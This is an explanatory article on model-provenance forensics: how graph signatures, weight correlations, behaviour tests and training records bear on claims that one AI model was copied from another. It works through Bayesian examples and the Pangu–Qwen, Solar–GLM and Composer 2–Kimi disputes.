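Rewriting graphs into a canonical form removes some disguises. For example, ONNX Runtime deletes Identity nodes, which pass their input on unchanged. Such rules would not remove ModelObfuscator's extra layers, because the model file lists them as inputs to real layers. The investigator would have to examine the software that runs the model to find out that it ignores the extra layers.

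A disguise can also attract attention. In the ten models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the disguise replaced the 50 type names used across 510 layers with 510 random names. Such a file needs its own modified software to run, which few ordinary models do. Neutral operations that no common export tool produces are also worth investigating, much like the malicious edits that Schulz and Evans first searched for.

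Unexplained structure justifies a closer look at the weights and behaviour, but it is not evidence of copying. The tools described above exist for owners protecting their own work, so the person who disguised a model may well own it.

### What a failed match shows

A model can match no signature because nobody has written one for its family. An investigator learns more from a failed match with one family's signature, but how much depends on how often that signature misses real members of the family.

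Let $m$ be the share of a family's models that its signature misses, and $f$ the share of other models that it wrongly matches. A failed match multiplies the odds that the model belongs to the family by

$$\frac{m}{1-f}.$$

In the ONNX Model Zoo test of ShadowGenes, $m$ was about 0.07 and $f$ was close to zero. If an investigator initially gave a model a 50% chance of belonging to the family, a failed match would reduce that probability to about 6%. If deliberate changes raised $m$ to 0.9, a failed match would barely change the probability, reducing it only to 47%.

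Nobody appears to have published a test of a graph-signature method against a deliberate opponent, so the real value of $m$ against one is unknown. Zhou and colleagues ran the closest test, but they used a general similarity score instead of signatures. A proper test would let an independent team alter the models and would report both missed copies and false matches. Until someone runs one, a failed match is fairly good evidence that an ordinary model from a family the library covers is not a copy, but weak evidence if the publisher has a reason to hide the model's origin.

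## What a structural match proves in a dispute over copying

When a suspect model matches, the investigator has to find out how often models that nobody copied match in the same way. Many teams train their own networks from published designs, so a correct match can still be weak evidence of copying.

### From a match to a probability

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the odds of copying after a match:

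$$\frac{P(\text{copied} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{independent} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{copied})}{P(\text{independent})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{copied})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{independent})}.$$

Here, "copied" means that the suspect's weights derive from the original's, and "independent" means that they don't. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the investigator's estimate before looking at the graph. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often copies match with how often independent models do.

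In two invented cases, an investigator initially puts the probability that the suspect is a copy at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and the matcher recognises 95% of copies. If 30% of independent models share the design, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. A match then raises the odds to 3.2 to 99, a probability of about 3%. If only 0.1% share it, the ratio is 950 and a match raises the probability to about 91%.

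A matcher that recognised every copy would hardly change either answer:

| Independent models with the design | Probability of copying, if the matcher recognises 95% of copies | Probability of copying, if it recognises all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 90.6% | 91.0% |

The rarity of the design therefore matters much more than the matcher's ability to recognise copies. Wrong matches also weaken the evidence, because they increase the share of independent models that match. If the matcher wrongly matched 0.5% of models with other designs, the probability of copying for the rare design would fall from 91% to about 62%.

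The prior odds also matter. If other evidence had already put the probability of copying at 50%, a match with the common design would raise it to 76%. That evidence might show that the suspect's developer had access to the original, or had too little computing power to train a model of that size. An investigator who found the pair by searching thousands of models should start with much lower odds than one who had a specific tip.

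### How common a design is

The share of independent models that have a given design depends on which models the investigator counts. A sensible group would be models built for the same task as the suspect and of about the same size and date. A public catalogue is a poor substitute. Qwen models make up 12.0% of Cisco's catalogue and 14.9% of VAIL's, and Chang and colleagues warn that both catalogues are curated selections, not samples from a defined population.

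It is also hard to be sure the models in the group are independent. Chang and colleagues used Google's and Meta's models for comparison because they have no documented descent from Qwen's weights, but did not treat their independence as proven. An investigator who mistakes hidden copies for independent models will overestimate how common a design is, and so underestimate the evidence from a match.

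A structural match is stronger evidence of copying if the developer trained the suspect model before the original design became public. While a company keeps a design secret, another team could match all its dimensions only through a leak, a copy or an unlikely coincidence. Once the company publishes the design and code, anyone can build it, so matches among independently trained models can quickly become more common.

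Some shared details are better evidence of copying than others. Two teams might both choose a width of 4,096 because it suits their hardware, but they are less likely to add the same redundant operator. Even an odd detail may come from shared code, though, because developers often publish code for others to use. Many of the patterns in HiddenLayer's DeepSeek graphs probably came from such code.

It is easier to estimate how often independent models would match in their weights than in their designs, because training runs normally start from different random numbers. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, calculate the probability that a correspondence between two models' weights arose by chance. They count two models that started from the same random numbers as related, even if neither developer ever had the other's trained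 weights. No similar calculation works for designs, because the number of teams that adopt a design depends on fashion, hardware and what others have published.

### Software birthmarks

In research on program theft, a "software birthmark" is a characteristic that an investigator can extract from two programs and compare to judge whether one is a copy of the other. A good birthmark should differ between independently written programs, even if they do the same job, and should stay the same when a copier changes a program without changing what it does. In terms of Bayes' rule, the first requirement keeps $P(\text{match} \mid \text{independent})$ low, and the second keeps $P(\text{match} \mid \text{copied})$ high.

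Graph signatures often still identify a copy that has been fine-tuned or converted to another file format. They are less reliable when the copy was deliberately disguised or made by distillation.

Signatures are poor at distinguishing independent models when the design is public. Programmers who solve the same problem independently normally write different programs, because they make many small decisions about the code. But two teams that train a ResNet-50 can load the same design from the same library without making any decisions about the graph, so their graphs can match even if neither team copied the other.

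A graph signature works better as a birthmark for the design than for the weights. If a company invents an unusual network and keeps it secret, a match would be good evidence that someone took the design, because the graph reflects many of the engineers' decisions. The match would not show whether they also took the weights.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5

In recent disputes over language models, accusers have relied mostly on weights, behaviour or stray text instead of graphs. In July 2025, the group HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The two models have different structures and tokenizers. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, while Qwen2.5-14B is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every text fragment.

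Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, that is, used the weights of a dense Qwen model to start a larger mixture-of-experts model and then trained the larger model further. For every layer, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices. This gave four curves for each model, showing how the standard deviation changed with depth.

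The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. The researchers also examined a model that its developers said they had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model, and found that its curves still resembled the original's.

The accusers also had evidence from Huawei's code. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, reports that it contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

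Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports Huawei's claim that it trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Huawei acknowledged using open-source code and said it had licensed and marked this code properly. Using Alibaba's code could explain the copyright notice even if Huawei didn't use Alibaba's weights.

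The analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived. In the days after Huawei's statement, the dispute remained an accusation and a denial.

Later tests support treating the correlation as serious but not conclusive evidence of copying. Zhang and Goldstein report results for the same method on LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated language models. The method identified 99.2% of the related models at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. If the prior odds of copying are 1 to 99, a match from a test this accurate raises the probability of copying to about 50%.

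Those error rates may not apply to Pangu, because Huawei reported training it on 13 trillion tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) found that the method gives high scores to models with a common base, but that its scores for independently trained models overlapped with those for different-sized models in the same series.

The curves may also provide less evidence than the number of layers suggests. If the spread of the weights changes gradually with depth, neighbouring layers carry nearly the same information, and two unrelated models with a similar trend can have a high correlation. A better check would compare Pangu with many independently trained models of similar depth and size.

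Yoon and colleagues also suggested that Huawei might have fabricated parts of its technical report. A correlation between weights can justify asking for training records, but it is not evidence of what the developers knew or intended.

### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the Korean company Psionic AI, claimed that Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Solar's developer, Upstage, was one of five teams in a Korean government project that required participants to train their models from scratch. The government was due to eliminate one team that month.

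Ko's main evidence came from the weights. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he found that some of the two models' normalization layers were 96.8% similar. Upstage also had to answer claims about its architecture, code and tokenizer.

The similarity was much weaker evidence than it looked. Normalization weights usually start at 1, and most stay positive during training, so two lists of them point in roughly the same direction even when the models are unrelated. If the entries of two independent lists both have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, their cosine similarity is about

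$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}.$$

This equals 0.968 when $s$ is about 18% of $m$. Two independent models could therefore reach Ko's figure if their normalization weights varied by about 18% around the same average. Subtracting each list's average before the comparison would remove this effect.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, made the same objection and said that the similarity would be high for any language model. According to Digital Today, he also argued that because the disputed layers contain only about 0.0004% of Solar's weights, the other 99.9996% were completely different from other models. This doesn't follow, because Ko's figure did not cover the remaining weights.

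Kim also said that Solar and the other model shared about 80,000 vocabulary entries, or 41% of Solar's 196,000, while tokenizers of the same family usually share more than 70%. The shared entries make up about 53% of the other model's smaller vocabulary of 150,000. Either figure suggests that the tokenizers differ, but a developer can replace a tokenizer and keep most of a model's weights.

Kim said that a team could use ideas from published architectures and still train a model from scratch, as long as it did not reuse another model's trained weights. He acknowledged that Upstage had used parts of Hugging Face's open-source code to make Solar easier to run. The Apache 2.0 licence permits this, and Upstage corrected its citation of the licence's source.

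Upstage's best evidence was its training records. On 2 January, it presented logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government, and streamed the event on YouTube. Ko apologised the next day and said he had gone public before doing further internal checks and cross-verification.

Checkpoints can show a model's development from random weights to its final form, but someone outside the company still has to confirm that the early checkpoints are unrelated to the suspected original and that the later ones lead to the released model. In this case an apology ended the dispute, but it doesn't replace that check.

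### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched its model Composer 2 in 2026 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. People used Composer 2 through Cursor's service, so they had no model file and couldn't compare its graph or weights with Kimi's.

VentureBeat reports that a developer, Fynn, discovered the connection within hours by routing the tool's internet traffic through a local program and finding the model's identifier in a request. This evidence was a label, which Cursor could have changed without altering the model.

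Cursor then confirmed the connection. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

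The accusers were therefore right that Composer descended from Kimi, but Moonshot's statement is strong evidence against unauthorised copying. Cursor's share of the computing shows how much it added, but doesn't change where the initial weights came from.

A model's behaviour can also reveal a connection when its label does not. In a 2024 case involving Llama3-V and a model from the MiniCPM family, the test was to give the modern characters for rare oracle bone inscriptions, an early form of Chinese writing. Few independent models are likely to have learned these, so correct answers are good evidence of a connection, just as a rare design is. Ordinary questions are less useful. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts.

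### What the law protects

The law treats designs and weights differently, and the details vary between countries. In the United States, copyright does not cover ideas, processes or methods of operation, so anyone can generally write their own code for a published architecture, although copyright can protect the original code. A patent can cover a qualifying network design, and it can apply even to someone who invented the same design independently.

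An unpublished architecture can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. US law forbids acquiring a trade secret by improper means, such as theft or breach of a duty of confidence, but independent invention and reverse engineering are not considered improper. A structural match can therefore support a trade secret claim even if the weights are unrelated, but the owner must also show how the suspect's developer obtained the design.

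It is less clear whether US copyright covers weights, because it requires a human author and an automatic training procedure produces the weights. Companies that keep their weights private can rely on trade secret law, while those that release them usually attach a licence.

A structural match cannot show a breach of a licence covering a model's weights, because it does not show that the suspect model contains those weights. Even if the suspect model does contain them, the licence may allow the use.

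An accuser may need to prove more than a structural match. For example, a user's post in the Cursor forum discussion *Share your experience with Composer 2!* quotes a clause in Kimi K2.5's licence that requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display Kimi's name.

To prove a breach of this clause, an accuser would have to show that the product used Kimi or a derivative, exceeded one of the limits and failed to display the name. They would also have to rule out a separate agreement with different terms, and Moonshot's statement suggests that Cursor had such an agreement. A graph could provide some evidence that the product was derived from Kimi, but no evidence on the other points.

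### An order of investigation

An investigator can save time by starting with cheap tests and using the results to choose more expensive ones:

| Stage | What the investigator does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Compares configuration files and searches the graph for signatures | A list of possible originals |
| Rarity | Finds out when the design became public and how many independent models use it | An estimate of how much a match counts |
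| Weights | Compares the suspect with possible originals and with independent models of the same design | Evidence of weight lineage |
| Behaviour | Tests unusual knowledge or internal activity | Evidence when the weights are unavailable or the copier distilled the original |
| Records | Examines training logs, checkpoints, code history and release dates | Evidence of how the developer made the model and which model came first |
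| Permission | Reads the licences and any private agreements | Whether the copier was entitled to use the model |

Evidence from different stages can be combined. In the invented case with the common design, the structural match raised the probability of copying from 1% to 3%. A weight test with the error rates that Zhang and Goldstein report for the Pangu method would then raise it to about 76%. This assumes that the test wrongly matches only 1% of independent models *with the same design*. If a shared design makes false matches more common, the two results are partly the same evidence, and the probability is lower than 76%.

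False matches also add up when an investigator searches for an unknown original. A test that wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs would produce an average of 1.5 false matches when run against the 150 or so base models in Cisco's database. The investigator should check a promising match with a different test, preferably one that uses other parts of the weights.

An investigator with other grounds for suspicion should compare two models' weights even if their structures don't match, because a search limited to one architecture would miss an upcycled Qwen or SOLAR's link to Mistral 7B.

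Records come late in this order because investigators often need the developer's cooperation to see them. It still makes sense to ask for them before making an accusation. Upstage took one day to answer Ko's allegation in public, and a private request might have produced the same evidence. Afterward, Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reported industry calls for a scientific and transparent verification system.

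Developers can make such checks easier by keeping records from the start. Chang and colleagues suggest a "model bill of materials", a list that can include the base weights, main datasets, teacher models and licences behind a model. An investigator would still need to test the list against the model, because a developer could leave a copied base model off the list.
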